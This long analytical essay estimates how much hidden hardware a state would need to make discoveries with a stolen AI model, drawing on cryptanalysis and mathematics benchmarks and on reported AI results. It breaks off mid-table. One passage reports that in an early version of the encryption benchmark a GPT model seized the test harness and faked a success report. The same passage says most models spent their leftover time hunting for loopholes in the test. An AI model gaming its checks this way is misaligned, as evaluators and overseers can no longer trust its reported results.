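How long a result takes depends mostly on how many tokens the model must write. The first two speeds in the table come from the machines described above. The third is an illustrative 2,000 tokens a second for two H200 servers running 100 sessions, roughly half the calculated ceiling.

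| Tokens needed | Apple desktop (15 a second) | Twelve V100s (184 a second) | Two H200 servers (2,000 a second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 19 hours | 1.5 hours | 8 minutes |
| 100 million | 77 days | 6 days | 14 hours |
| 10 billion | 21 years | 21 months | 58 days |
| 1 trillion | 2,100 years | 170 years | 16 years |

The machines run different models, so a token from one may be more useful than a token from another. The times for the two servers assume that the work divides into many independent parts. A single chain of reasoning, in which each step depends on the last, can't be split across 100 sessions, so it would run at the speed of one.

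Mistral reports coding tests in which models used millions of tokens per task on average. Much of that would be code and test results that the model read, which takes less time than writing. Two servers can easily handle a task of this size. A problem that takes a thousand attempts of this size could occupy them for weeks, and one that takes a million would be infeasible.

### Ord's argument that stolen weights are worth less

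Ord notes in his report on inference scaling that if developers improve AI mainly by letting it think longer, the same chips can run fewer copies. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has estimated that the chips used to train a model could then run millions of copies of it. A hundredfold increase in inference per task would reduce that to tens of thousands, and would reduce the hundred copies on two hidden servers to one.

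Ord also expects the first human-level systems to be expensive. Each tenfold increase in inference could raise the cost of a task by up to ten times, so these systems might at first cost more than the people they could replace. They might also be slow. Amodei has put the speed of AI at 10 to 100 times human speed, but using 100 times as much inference could reduce this to 0.1 to 1 times human speed. A state with two servers might then be able to run only one expert-level copy, which would work no faster than a human expert.

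If inference costs more than training, stealing a model's weights saves little, because the thief still has to pay to run the model. Ord makes a similar point about open-weight models, which would be less useful to anyone without the hardware to run them at length.

AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go, shows how much thinking time can add. Ord describes how it combined a trained network with a search that ran the network thousands of times to choose a move. With the search, it had an estimated rating of 5,185, while the network alone had a rating of 3,055. The best human players at the time were in the low 3,000s. Someone who stole the network and had almost no hardware would have had a player of professional strength. With more hardware, or much more time for each move, they could have used the same network to beat every human player.

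The argument is strongest against a state that wants to use a stolen model throughout its economy. Ord makes an exception for a thief with only a few tasks, because a user could spend 100,000 times the normal amount of inference on a few important problems and get results that would otherwise require a much better model. But two servers run about a hundred copies at normal levels of inference, so a task scaled up that far would take a thousand times as long as it normally takes one copy. A one-hour task would take six weeks, and a 60-hour task nearly seven years.

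### How the argument fares against later models

Ord's case about stolen weights assumed that trained models would stay at about the level of GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model when he wrote in October 2025, or improve only slowly, so most further gains would come from inference. A year later, training was still producing large improvements in at least some models. Mistral reports that three more weeks of training raised Large 4's score on a test of programming tasks from 28% to 41%, while the model wrote 30% fewer tokens. On another set of coding tests, it roughly tied with the Chinese model GLM-5.3 while using 47% fewer tokens per task. These are Mistral's own figures, but if they are typical, much of the improvement goes into the weights, and anyone who steals them gets it too.

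Ord saw how training could reduce the thinking a model needs to reach an answer. DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero's network to imitate the moves it chose with the help of search, then added search to the improved network and repeated the process. Each round improved the moves the network could choose without search. Ord was unsure whether this would work for language models and pointed out that no company had visibly succeeded. Mistral doesn't claim to have used this method, but any training that gets the same answer from fewer tokens weakens the protection that a hardware shortage provides.

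Smaller models are also catching up with larger ones. In independent tests from October 2026, GLM-5.3-Flash scored 42 on a general index of ability and the preview of Mistral Large 4 scored 38, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*. GLM-5.3-Flash has 320 billion parameters, less than a third as many as Mistral Large 4. At half a byte each, those parameters would take up about 160 GB, only slightly more than one H200 holds. About two years earlier, Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, said in ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute* that any given capability becomes easier to access over time. He gave the example of a task that once took 500 hours of chip time and might now take 100.

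Other results from the same tests support Ord's view that inference can be expensive and its cost hard to predict. GLM-5.3 and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 45 and 46, and both use about 40 billion parameters per token, but GLM-5.3 cost about 15 times as much per task. Some of that gap may come from the companies' prices rather than the amount of computing their models do. Even so, a model's size and score aren't enough to predict what one copy costs to run.

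Ord's arithmetic about the number of copies doesn't depend on what happens to training. His conclusion about stolen weights has held up less well, because developers have kept improving the weights as well as the use of inference. For uses that need only a few copies, his exception may matter more than his main argument, because a state that knows which problem it wants to solve can devote all its hardware to it.

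### Models of unknown size

All these estimates rely on open-weight models, but a state would probably prefer to steal a better one. In Mistral's blind comparison of code from different models, graders preferred Anthropic's closed model Claude Opus 5.5 to Mistral Large 4 in 78% of cases. Companies don't publish the sizes of the leading closed models. Heim said in the same interview that OpenAI had not released the architecture of any model since GPT-4. Outsiders also generally don't know how many parallel attempts a company runs to produce each reply.

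Memory needs grow in proportion to model size, so a wrong guess about size would throw off the hardware estimate by about the same factor. A closed model might have 10 trillion parameters, about ten times as many as Mistral Large 4. At one byte each, the weights would take up 10,000 GB, and the state would need about ten servers with eight H200s each. These would count as 80 H100e and draw up to about 100 kilowatts. Five servers with eight B300s each would also be enough, or three if the model still worked well at half a byte per parameter. A model with 100 trillion parameters, at one byte each, would need about 90 H200 servers and nearly a megawatt.

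The largest open-weight model in the October tests, Kimi K3, had 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, its weights would fit on two servers with eight B300s each. If the best closed models are about that large, one or two modern servers are enough to run them. If they are several times larger, running even one copy would take more hardware than this definition of few-copy use allows, but that hardware could also run many more copies. Ten H200 servers holding a 10-trillion-parameter model would have about 1,280 GB of memory left, enough for dozens of sessions even if each needed twice the working memory assumed here.

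## Tests with fixed budgets: how often a small amount of computing finds a hard result

Whether a hundred copies on two servers can find a particular result depends on the success rate per attempt. The rates used so far were illustrative, but two tests from 2026 measured actual rates on hard problems, under limits that a state with 16 chips could roughly match. AI models tried to break encryption schemes in one test and to solve open problems in mathematics in the other.

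### Breaking encryption schemes in two hours

*CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 191 real cryptographic schemes. Most were entries in public competitions that NIST, the US standards agency, held to choose new standards. Their designers meant them to be secure, so their flaws were unintentional. Three of the researchers work at Anthropic, which made three of the five models.

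Tier 1 of the benchmark contains 49 schemes that people already know how to break in practice. Tier 2 contains 142 schemes for which the researchers knew of no attack fast enough to qualify. Some of these may have no practical flaw, so the models tried them at full strength and in three weakened versions. A challenge set covers widely used ciphers such as AES, weakened until the best known attack works in theory but would take far too long to carry out.

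A model had two hours to study a scheme's source code and write a program to break it, using eight processor cores and 20 GB of memory, about as much as a good desktop computer has. The program then had up to two more hours to succeed against freshly generated secrets. If guessing could succeed by chance, the program had to be right at least 17 times out of 20. Each model made two separate attempts at every scheme and had to succeed only once.

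| Model | Tier 1 schemes broken (of 49) | Tier 2 schemes broken in any version (of 142) | Tier 2 schemes broken at full strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 32 | 24 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36 | 37 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 37 | 29 | 9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 37 | 31 | 10 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 42 | 61 | 12 |

GLM-5.2 did worst, but it is an open-weight model, so a state could download it instead of stealing it.

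The results in the last column are less alarming than they look. Between them, the five models broke 14 schemes at full strength, but only two of those had a real flaw in their design, or about one in seventy of the Tier 2 schemes. Ten others fell to bugs in the designers' sample code, and two to gaps in the written specification. None of the 14 is among the widely used ciphers in the challenge set. A code bug is still useful to a spy agency whose target runs that code, but the target can fix it with a patch.

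In Tier 1, about 78% of each model's successes exploited the design. The models may have recalled these attacks from training, since the attacks are published. The researchers checked this with AIMer, a signature scheme whose efficient attack appeared in May 2026, after the models' training data ended. They tested six models with five amounts of data about the secret key. Four models succeeded with at least one of the three largest amounts, but none succeeded with either of the two smallest, where the published attack still works. With one of those two amounts, the published attack takes only about an hour, so the models probably lacked the idea rather than the time. No model rediscovered the attack's central method with any amount of data.

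### What eight times as much time bought

Fluri and colleagues also plotted success against running time, cost and tokens. Mythos 5 succeeded far more often than the other models once it had a large enough budget. They then reran it on the whole benchmark with 16 hours per task instead of two. It broke 47 of the 49 Tier 1 schemes, up from 42, and 75 Tier 2 schemes in at least one version, up from 61. The number it broke at full strength rose from 12 to 21, but most of the nine additions came from faulty code.

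The extra time mainly helped Mythos 5 finish attacks it had already worked out. In about 49 of the 57 tasks that changed from failure to success, Mythos 5 had already found the weakness in the two-hour run. One example is SIKE, which had reached the fourth round of a NIST competition before people broke it. None of the five models could break it in two hours, but Mythos 5 broke it in 8.9 hours.

The other models failed for similar reasons. They often named the right attack but then handed the problem to a general-purpose solver that couldn't finish in time, or they ran out of time before their program worked. When the researchers supplied a document describing the known attack, Opus 4.8 went from 36 Tier 1 successes to 45, mostly because it then avoided needlessly hard targets. Mythos 5 gained only two successes.

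This pattern favours a state with few copies, which can let each one work for days. Fluri and colleagues report that in a meaningful fraction of the failures at 16 hours, the model had found a real break but not turned it into a working program. They suggest that modest human help could rescue some of these attempts, and such a state has programmers who could provide it. Many of the remaining tasks would take more computing than any practical budget allows.

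The hardware requirement is small. The benchmark has about 600 tasks, counting the weakened versions. A hundred copies running at the speed of a commercial service would need about a day to make two two-hour attempts at each task. Copies on hidden servers would probably be slower, but they could still finish within days.

### Open mathematical problems at $300 each

Success was much rarer in mathematics. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested models on 68 unproven conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed or popularised. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, picked them from the 652 still open, choosing only those whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal.

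For each conjecture, a model had to submit a machine-checkable proof or disproof in Lean. It got one attempt per conjecture, which ended when it had cost $300 at the developer's list prices or run for 72 hours. The model could use mathematical software and an offline collection of papers, but not the internet.

A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, one for $218 in 15 hours and the other for $247 in 16 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom estimated that the expected cost of a solution was roughly $10,000.

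They then gave Astra more attempts, many with larger budgets or a different setup. These were less systematic, and some problems got more attempts than others. Astra's combined record is:

| Problem | Successes | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 attempts | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
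| 56 others | 0 of 172 | none |

Problem 1 dates from 1931 and was probably the oldest Erdős problem still open. Astra's cheaper disproof cost about as much as a budget phone.

The attempts cost more than $220,000 in total. The 14 successful ones account for about $4,600 of that, or 2%, and nearly all the rest was spent on failed attempts. A state that knew in advance which problems its model could solve would need very little hardware, but it can't know this without trying them.

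The failures were also strongly correlated. Astra succeeded in about 7% of these attempts overall. If every problem had been equally hard, it would have solved about 13 of the 61 problems in the table, according to the attempts formula. It solved five, two of them on every attempt, and never solved the other 56. A state that needs an answer to one particular question will most likely not get it from a few attempts.

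The first round of attempts also solved more problems per dollar than the later ones. Because Astra's price wasn't yet public, the researchers tracked its spending at an older model's price, and most attempts actually cost between $545 and $572. The round therefore cost about $37,000 in total. It also produced the $405 solution to problem 1, which they left out of the official score because it was over budget. All the later spending solved only two more problems.

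### From dollars to chip-hours

Dividing these sums by the price of renting a chip gives a rough estimate of the hardware used. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reports a rental price of $2.95 an hour for an H100 in late November.

| Spending at list price | What it paid for | H100-hours | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 | one attempt at the budget limit | 102 | 6 hours |
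| $10,000 | expected cost of one solution | 3,400 | 9 days |
| $220,000 | all of Astra's attempts | 75,000 | 6 months |

By this measure, Astra's two official solutions each used about five chips for 15 or 16 hours, so sixteen chips could work on three such problems at once.

The conversion depends on which price one uses. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) also gives a median advertised rate of $3.53 in mid-October. A quote in Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 five-year closed-end price rises to 84,000, index still consolidates* works out at 14.58 yuan an hour, or roughly $2. The six months become about five at the highest of these prices and about nine at the lowest. An H200 rents for $6.88 an hour, so the same $220,000 would pay for 16 of them for less than three months.

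List prices probably overstate the hardware needed by a good deal, because they also cover the developer's profit, its research and the chips it keeps idle for busy periods. This is partly offset because a developer may pay less for its chips than the rental price, and a large commercial installation gets more work out of each chip than two hidden servers would.

Token counts are another way to check how much computing a run needs. The Decoder's *Anthropic says its Mythos model found vulnerabilities in cryptographic algorithms* describes a run that used roughly a billion tokens and cost about $100,000. At the H100 price, $100,000 would rent 16 chips for 88 days. But two H200 servers generating 2,000 tokens a second, the rate assumed earlier for Mistral Large 4, would produce a billion tokens in about six days.

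If Mythos needs about as much computing per token as Mistral Large 4, the list price overstates the hardware needed about fifteenfold. The same factor would shrink the six months for Astra to about two weeks. But a model that needed ten times as much computing per token would take nearly two months to write the billion tokens, which removes most of the discrepancy, and it might not fit on 16 chips. All of Astra's attempts could therefore take weeks or months, and a patient state could wait even for the longer estimate.

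### A better model or more attempts

In the theoretical comparison, making a model ten times more likely to succeed had the same effect as using ten times the hardware. The tests suggest that on hard problems a better model can help even more than that. Astra solved problems 74 and 126 in all ten of its attempts, while the other four models each tried both problems once and failed. That would be very unlikely if they were nearly as good at these problems as Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on both even though it costs about half as much per token as Astra, so the same $300 bought it about twice as many tokens.

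The encryption test supports the same conclusion. In two hours, Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke nine of the Tier 1 schemes and its successor, Sonnet 4.6, broke 34. In Tier 2, Mythos 5 broke 24 more schemes than Opus 4.8 in two hours, but giving Mythos 5 eight times as long added only 14. Fluri and colleagues didn't test Opus 4.8 with the longer limit, which might have narrowed the gap. But Mythos 5's lead appeared only with enough computing, so extra hardware seems to help a better model more.

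Running only a few attempts at a time may therefore be less of a handicap than relying on an ageing model. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a running list of solutions by anyone, with or without AI, shows that 17 of the 68 Erdős problems had been solved by 29 October 2026. OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month settled many of them. At least five of the 17 must come from the group on which Astra had failed 172 times. The list includes solutions obtained at any cost, so it doesn't show how much of the progress came from better models and how much from larger budgets. But a state that stole Astra in August and spent the autumn repeating failed attempts could easily have fallen behind people with access to a newer model. An agreement that froze declared models would remove some of that disadvantage.

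### What easy checking hides

Both tests needed tasks that a computer could mark. A few copies do best on such tasks, so the tests' success rates shouldn't be applied to weapon concepts or strategic advice.

Even in cryptography, some discoveries can't be checked by running them. Fluri and colleagues left out theoretical attacks, which show that a cipher is weaker than its designers claimed but would take too long to carry out. The Decoder reports that people who weren't experts in cryptography spent several hundred hours checking the results of the $100,000 run. If the token-based estimate of six days is right, people could well take longer to check the results than 16 chips would take to produce them.

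An automatic checker also has to resist cheating by the model. In an early version of the encryption benchmark, a GPT model took control of the program that ran the test and faked a report of success, which the checker accepted. When models failed to find a flaw in a full-strength scheme, most spent their remaining time looking for loopholes in the test. A state that left a covert model to search unsupervised would need a checker that could reject fake results.

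The models had help that a state's own search might not provide. They were told that every scheme could be broken efficiently. This was true in Tier 1, where knowing that a flaw exists is a valuable hint, but for many Tier 2 schemes nobody knew whether it was true. The mathematical problems were also already chosen and precisely stated, and Adamczewski and Bloom point out that finding the right question is often the harder part of research. Codebreakers usually start with a question because they know which cipher the target uses, while someone looking for a new principle of submarine detection has to find a promising question first.

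The tests were too strict in some respects. A proof written for people can cite a known theorem, but a Lean proof may have to prove that theorem from scratch. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) mentions an AI-generated solution to another Erdős problem that took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean. A model could have found a correct argument and spent the rest of its $300 failing to formalise it. A state with good mathematicians could have them read the 18 pages instead, though checking the proof this way would take more work.

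The encryption test also left out some strong models. Safeguards in GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 blocked the evaluation, and the researchers could use Mythos 5 only through their colleagues at Anthropic. A state that had the weights and ran the model itself wouldn't need a company's permission.

### Whether a secret flaw stays secret

A hidden discovery is valuable only until someone else makes it. One of the two design flaws in the encryption test gives some evidence of how soon that might happen. The flaw was in SpoC, a scheme from NIST's 2019–2023 competition for encryption on small devices. Earlier published attacks worked only on weakened versions of SpoC or needed large amounts of data to attack a smaller variant. Without access to each other's work, Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 found the same attack, which recovers the full secret key from the complete scheme. As far as the researchers know,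 nobody had reported it before.

The flaw had apparently escaped human analysts for years, but two models found it within hours. Sonnet 5 was far weaker than Mythos 5 on Tier 2 as a whole, breaking 29 schemes to Mythos 5's 61. If a state had found the flaw with a covert Mythos 5, its lead in capability would not have protected the secret, because a rival could have found the flaw with a much weaker model.

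This is a single case, and the two models were not fully independent. Anthropic made both, so they probably share training data and habits of reasoning, which would make them more likely to find the same flaws. GPT-5.5, GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 all missed the flaw in their two runs. Only Mythos 5 found the other design flaw, in a scheme called KINDI, even though it rested on an error in the designers' published security proof. By contrast, all five models exploited the specification gap in LIMA. So a strong model would find some flaws that other models miss, but the state running it would have trouble telling which ones.

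On the researchers' first reading, Astra's six disproofs of problem 74 use three distinct arguments, and its four proofs of problem 126 also use three. When a result can be reached by several arguments, a rival doesn't have to find the original one. Anyone with Astra and a few hundred dollars could probably have solved either problem. But the four other models failed on both, so a rival without a comparable model might have needed much longer.

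Rivals also have to know which problem to work on. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the blogger thezvi quotes Ryan Fedasiuk's observation that Sol and Fable proved one of Astra's earlier results after it became public, using only their ordinary chat interfaces. Thezvi thinks the obstacle is often just asking the right question. OpenAI had told everyone which question was worth asking when it announced the result, but a state that kept its discovery secret would give rivals no such clue.

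That protection is weaker for ciphers, because everyone knows which ones matter. Fluri and colleagues released their benchmark partly so that designers can use AI to test new schemes before anyone relies on them. If governments routinely tested ciphers already in use the same way, with declared models and far more hardware than any cheat could hide, they would probably find flaws like SpoC's before a cheat did.

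## Reported discoveries: encryption weaknesses and mathematical results found with AI

The tests on encryption schemes and Erdős problems fixed their tasks in advance and counted every failure. AI companies have also announced discoveries about more important targets, including encryption standards in use and two of the most famous problems in mathematics. These companies had far more hardware than a cheating state could hide, and they chose which results to announce. What the discoveries imply for a covert model depends on how much computing each took, how much humans contributed, and what the result would have been worth to someone who kept it secret.

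### HAWK, a scheme nobody was using yet

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a way of proving that a message or piece of software comes from its supposed sender. Its designers meant it to withstand quantum computers, and it had reached the third round of a NIST competition after two years of expert review. In July 2026, Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a much better attack on HAWK. Finding, developing and verifying the attack took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000 at list prices.

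HAWK relies on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. To recover the secret key, an attacker must find a hidden transformation between two lattices. A paper by Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles had already suggested a way to do this, according to The Hacker News (2026). Earlier work had proved that a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice would make an attack possible, but had not shown whether an attacker could find such a symmetry, which Mythos then did.

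For the smallest version, HAWK-256, the expected number of steps in an attack fell from $2^{64}$ to $2^{38}$, a factor of about 67 million. SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026) reports that recovering a key takes three hours and 42 minutes on a server with 96 processor cores. If the steps in both attacks take equally long, the old attack would have taken about 28,000 years on that server.

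The designers published HAWK-256 only as a target for codebreakers. The versions they proposed for real use have longer keys and are still impractical to attack. But the new attack halves the effective key length, so HAWK would need keys twice as long to be as secure as its designers intended. It would then lose much of its appeal. The designers withdrew HAWK from the competition the day after the announcement, according to the news site ITWeb.

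The person supervising Mythos had a background in theoretical computer science but wasn't an expert on lattices. Their advice was mostly about project management, such as how to keep track of ideas. Several copies worked together. One rejected the crucial idea as infeasible before another made it work, which is a reason to run more than one copy but hardly a reason to run thousands.

The flaw would have been of little use as a secret, because nobody was using HAWK. A state could have kept it secret in the hope that NIST would adopt the scheme. But it would still have needed a further advance to forge signatures at the proposed key lengths, and other codebreakers would have had years to follow up the same published hint.

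### Seven rounds of AES

AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, scrambles data in repeated rounds. AES-128 has ten rounds, and researchers study versions with fewer to learn how large its safety margin is. Mythos sped up the best attack of one type on the seven-round version by a factor of 200 to 800.

The earlier attack had to try 256 values at one stage and look each one up in an enormous table prepared in advance. Mythos devised a kind of fingerprint that is the same for all 256, so one lookup is enough. The fingerprint takes longer to compute, but Mythos made up for much of the extra work by reducing computation elsewhere.

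No state could use the result, because the attacker would need the victim to encrypt $2^{105}$ messages of the attacker's choosing, or about 40 million trillion trillion. The attack also works only on the weakened cipher.

This was the billion-token run whose hardware needs were discussed earlier. The researcher in charge supplied no mathematics but had to keep Mythos working on the problem. Mythos at first replied that nobody could improve on the known attacks, and later tried to switch to another cipher. The researcher told it to stay on AES and look for something worth publishing. Mythos produced the main idea about three days after starting on seven-round AES and refined the attack over the next few days. Two researchers took nearly a month to check it.

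Mythos then found practical attacks on 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for small devices, and on 6 of the 32 rounds of Serpent. It also found smaller improvements against three other designs. Anthropic mentions early runs on AES that found nothing, but it doesn't list the ciphers against which Mythos found nothing. Without that list, nobody can work out how often spending $100,000 produces a result like these.

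### The lattice papers

ML-KEM and ML-DSA are encryption standards that NIST published in 2024 to replace ones that a quantum computer could break. Two parties use ML-KEM to agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA produces digital signatures. Keegan Ryan, an engineer at the security firm Trail of Bits, notes in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (2026) that Chrome, Safari, Signal and iMessage already use or support ML-KEM.

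On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattices, with results from unreleased Claude models. The most prominent result is a quantum algorithm for some of the problems behind both standards. These standards use structured lattices, whose extra regularity makes the schemes efficient, and the algorithm exploits that regularity. Its running time grows as

$$n^{O(\log n)}$$

where $n$ is the size of each structured component. This is much slower growth than cryptographers had believed possible, but the algorithm is no faster at the sizes in use. To see how both can be true, take two methods with invented running times. The old one needs $2^{n/2}$ steps and the new one $2^{10(\log_2 n)^2}$. When $n$ is 4,096, the new method wins, with $2^{1440}$ steps against $2^{2048}$. When $n$ is 256, as it is in both standards, the new method needs $2^{640}$ steps and the old one only $2^{128}$.

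The attack is also far from practical. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 independent cryptographers, estimated in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that attacking the smallest versions of the standards would take far more than $2^{1000}$ quantum operations, even under assumptions that favour the attacker. Anthropic tried to extend the method into a practical threat and failed, according to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026).

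Several members of the panel had received the results two weeks before publication. They and Ryan agree that the attack threatens nothing now in use, but Ryan still considers the algorithm a claim that cryptographers need to study. "You can't just use a machine and check it," he told the Wall Street Journal, in a report republished by Hindustan Times as *Anthropic’s AI Finds Crack in Quantum-Proof Encryption Standards*. The quantum computer the algorithm needs doesn't exist, so nobody can test it the way Anthropic tested the HAWK attack.

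A state that had made this discovery in secret couldn't have used it to read any messages, but might still have benefited. The other three papers increased Anthropic's confidence in unstructured lattices, which lack the extra regularity. The state could have moved its most sensitive communications to these while its rivals went on installing ML-KEM. US agencies, for example, must switch their most important systems to quantum-resistant key exchange by the end of 2030, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*. The state could also have tried to improve the attack before anyone else knew about the weakness. CIRG expects improvements soon, but doesn't know whether they will reduce the computation needed to break the standards.

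A state that kept the discovery secret might not have held its lead for long, because public research could have led others to the same result. Experts were already arguing about the danger of structured lattices in June, when *Understanding lattice risks* (2026), on the cr.yp.to blog, disputed a claim that the risk to ML-KEM was not severe. In October, OpenAI published a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how fast any algorithm can solve a certain problem. CIRG notes that researchers have since used the disproof to devise slightly better attacks on structured lattices that need no quantum computer.

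### Navier–Stokes with ten thousand copies

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For about 90 years, mathematicians didn't know whether a smooth flow could break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. The question is one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that an unreleased model, significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, had found an answer. The model's answer is that a fluid that starts at rest can break down in this way if a suitable smooth force acts on it.

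A group of about 10,000 copies found the solution 88 hours after the effort began. The work on this problem produced about 130 billion tokens. Astra then took 17 hours to write and verify the proof in Lean. OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Business Today's *Anthropic's Claude AI takes on 167 year old maths mystery* repeats the Guardian's figure of $15 million.

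OpenAI's staff directed the search but did not supply the proof. They gave groups of copies different versions of the question and encouraged them to try different approaches. Later, they used another AI tool to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. They had started work on every open Millennium problem, then moved copies to Navier–Stokes when it looked most promising. Work on all the problems used about 300 billion tokens, more than half of them on problems other than Navier–Stokes.

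Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result. A month later, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean code and the written paper don't contain the same proof. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. In November, many people considered the result credible, but it had not received formal recognition, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

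A smaller result from the same week is more relevant to a covert model. The Euler equations are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity, the internal friction of a fluid. OpenAI reports that nearly 100 copies solved the corresponding problem for these equations, with no outside force, in about 50 hours. Two H200 servers could run about that many copies if the model is no more demanding than Mistral Large 4. OpenAI then gave this solution to the copies working on Navier–Stokes. Nobody tested whether the same 100 copies could have gone on to solve the larger problem in a few months.

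### How a rumour started the race

OpenAI began its effort because of a false rumour that someone else had solved two Millennium problems. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had in fact solved the Euler problem for a fluid with an outside force acting on it, and were working towards Navier–Stokes. Buckmaster accused OpenAI of learning about their progress and adopting their method. According to Scientific American, OpenAI's final solution used a method similar to theirs, but OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck denied that their work had influenced it.

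Whichever account is right, a vague and inaccurate rumour led a rival to deploy thousands of copies, and the rival had an answer within five days. A state with a secret discovery would therefore have to hide that it had made one at all. This is hardest when the rival has a lot of hardware, because it has enough to spare to act on a weak hint.

The proof would have been useless as a secret. No real fluid can move infinitely fast, so the result describes a limitation of the equations and gives engineers nothing to build. Alpöge and Buckmaster have since claimed a stronger result, in which the equations break down without any outside force. Nobody outside their team had checked it when Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* described it in late November.

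### Hundreds of results from single copies

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model and grouped them into 372 families of related results. It had given the model about 4,000 problems. The average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium service, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

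OpenAI told Scientific American that almost every manuscript came from one prompt to one copy. If so, these are the clearest examples of discoveries that need almost no hardware. But OpenAI didn't publish the prompts, and nobody outside the company can run the model. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* quotes MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who advises treating such claims as unverified until others can reproduce them.

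OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. About 42% of the main results had a Lean version when Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* described the collection. Mathematicians will have to check the rest by reading them, which could take months or years.

Unlike most announcements, this one included the number of problems attempted. If each family counts as one solved problem, the model solved about 9%. The true rate could be higher, since OpenAI published only results it considered significant, or lower, since some proofs may be wrong. At three hours per problem, a hundred copies could work through all 4,000 problems in five days. If ChatGPT Pro runs ten attempts at once for each user, the same hundred copies would need 50 days, or longer if failures take more time than successes.

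That would suit a state with a long list of acceptable targets, but pure mathematics yields few secrets worth stealing a model for. The disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which OpenAI released separately later that month, is a partial exception because it can be used against structured lattices. But other researchers had to find that connection, and the resulting attacks are only slightly better than earlier ones.

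### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are spread along the number line. On 20 November 2026, Alpöge released a proof he found with Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean code, and he has said he doesn't yet fully understand it.

The proof passed its most important checks within a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies both the statement and the proof. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several independent programs accepted every step. Two other tools confirmed that the code proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, not a similar but easier one, as it appears in Mathlib, a public library of mathematics written in Lean. The Clay Institute will consider a prize only after publication, general acceptance and a wait of at least two years, according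 to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*.

Alpöge worked with Claude for about six weeks, according to Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem*. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster* reports that he chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood, and that Claude then supplied key steps and, by his account, far outpaced him near the end. This expert guidance makes the case weaker evidence for what a model can do alone than the HAWK attack, whose supervisor wasn't an expert. Alpöge's announcement didn't name the version of Claude, so the hardware it ran on is hard to estimate.

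Anthropic had been working on the hypothesis with Claude in August and said then that it didn't expect its methods to lead to a proof. Evidently, even a model's developer can't reliably tell which problems the model can solve.

A secret proof would have had little practical value. Mathematicians already assumed that the hypothesis was true, so a codebreaker could have done the same and tested whether the resulting attack worked. The proof's author might not have kept the lead for long either. On the same day, Ravi Vakil announced a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI. Mathematicians are still working through that draft, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

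### The same discoveries on two servers

Token counts allow a rough comparison between these discoveries and what hidden hardware could produce. The table assumes two H200 servers that generate 2,000 tokens a second, as in the earlier estimates for Mistral Large 4. The last column assumes a model that needs ten times as much computing per token.

| Discovery | Time reported | Tokens written | Time on two servers | Time with a model ten times as demanding |
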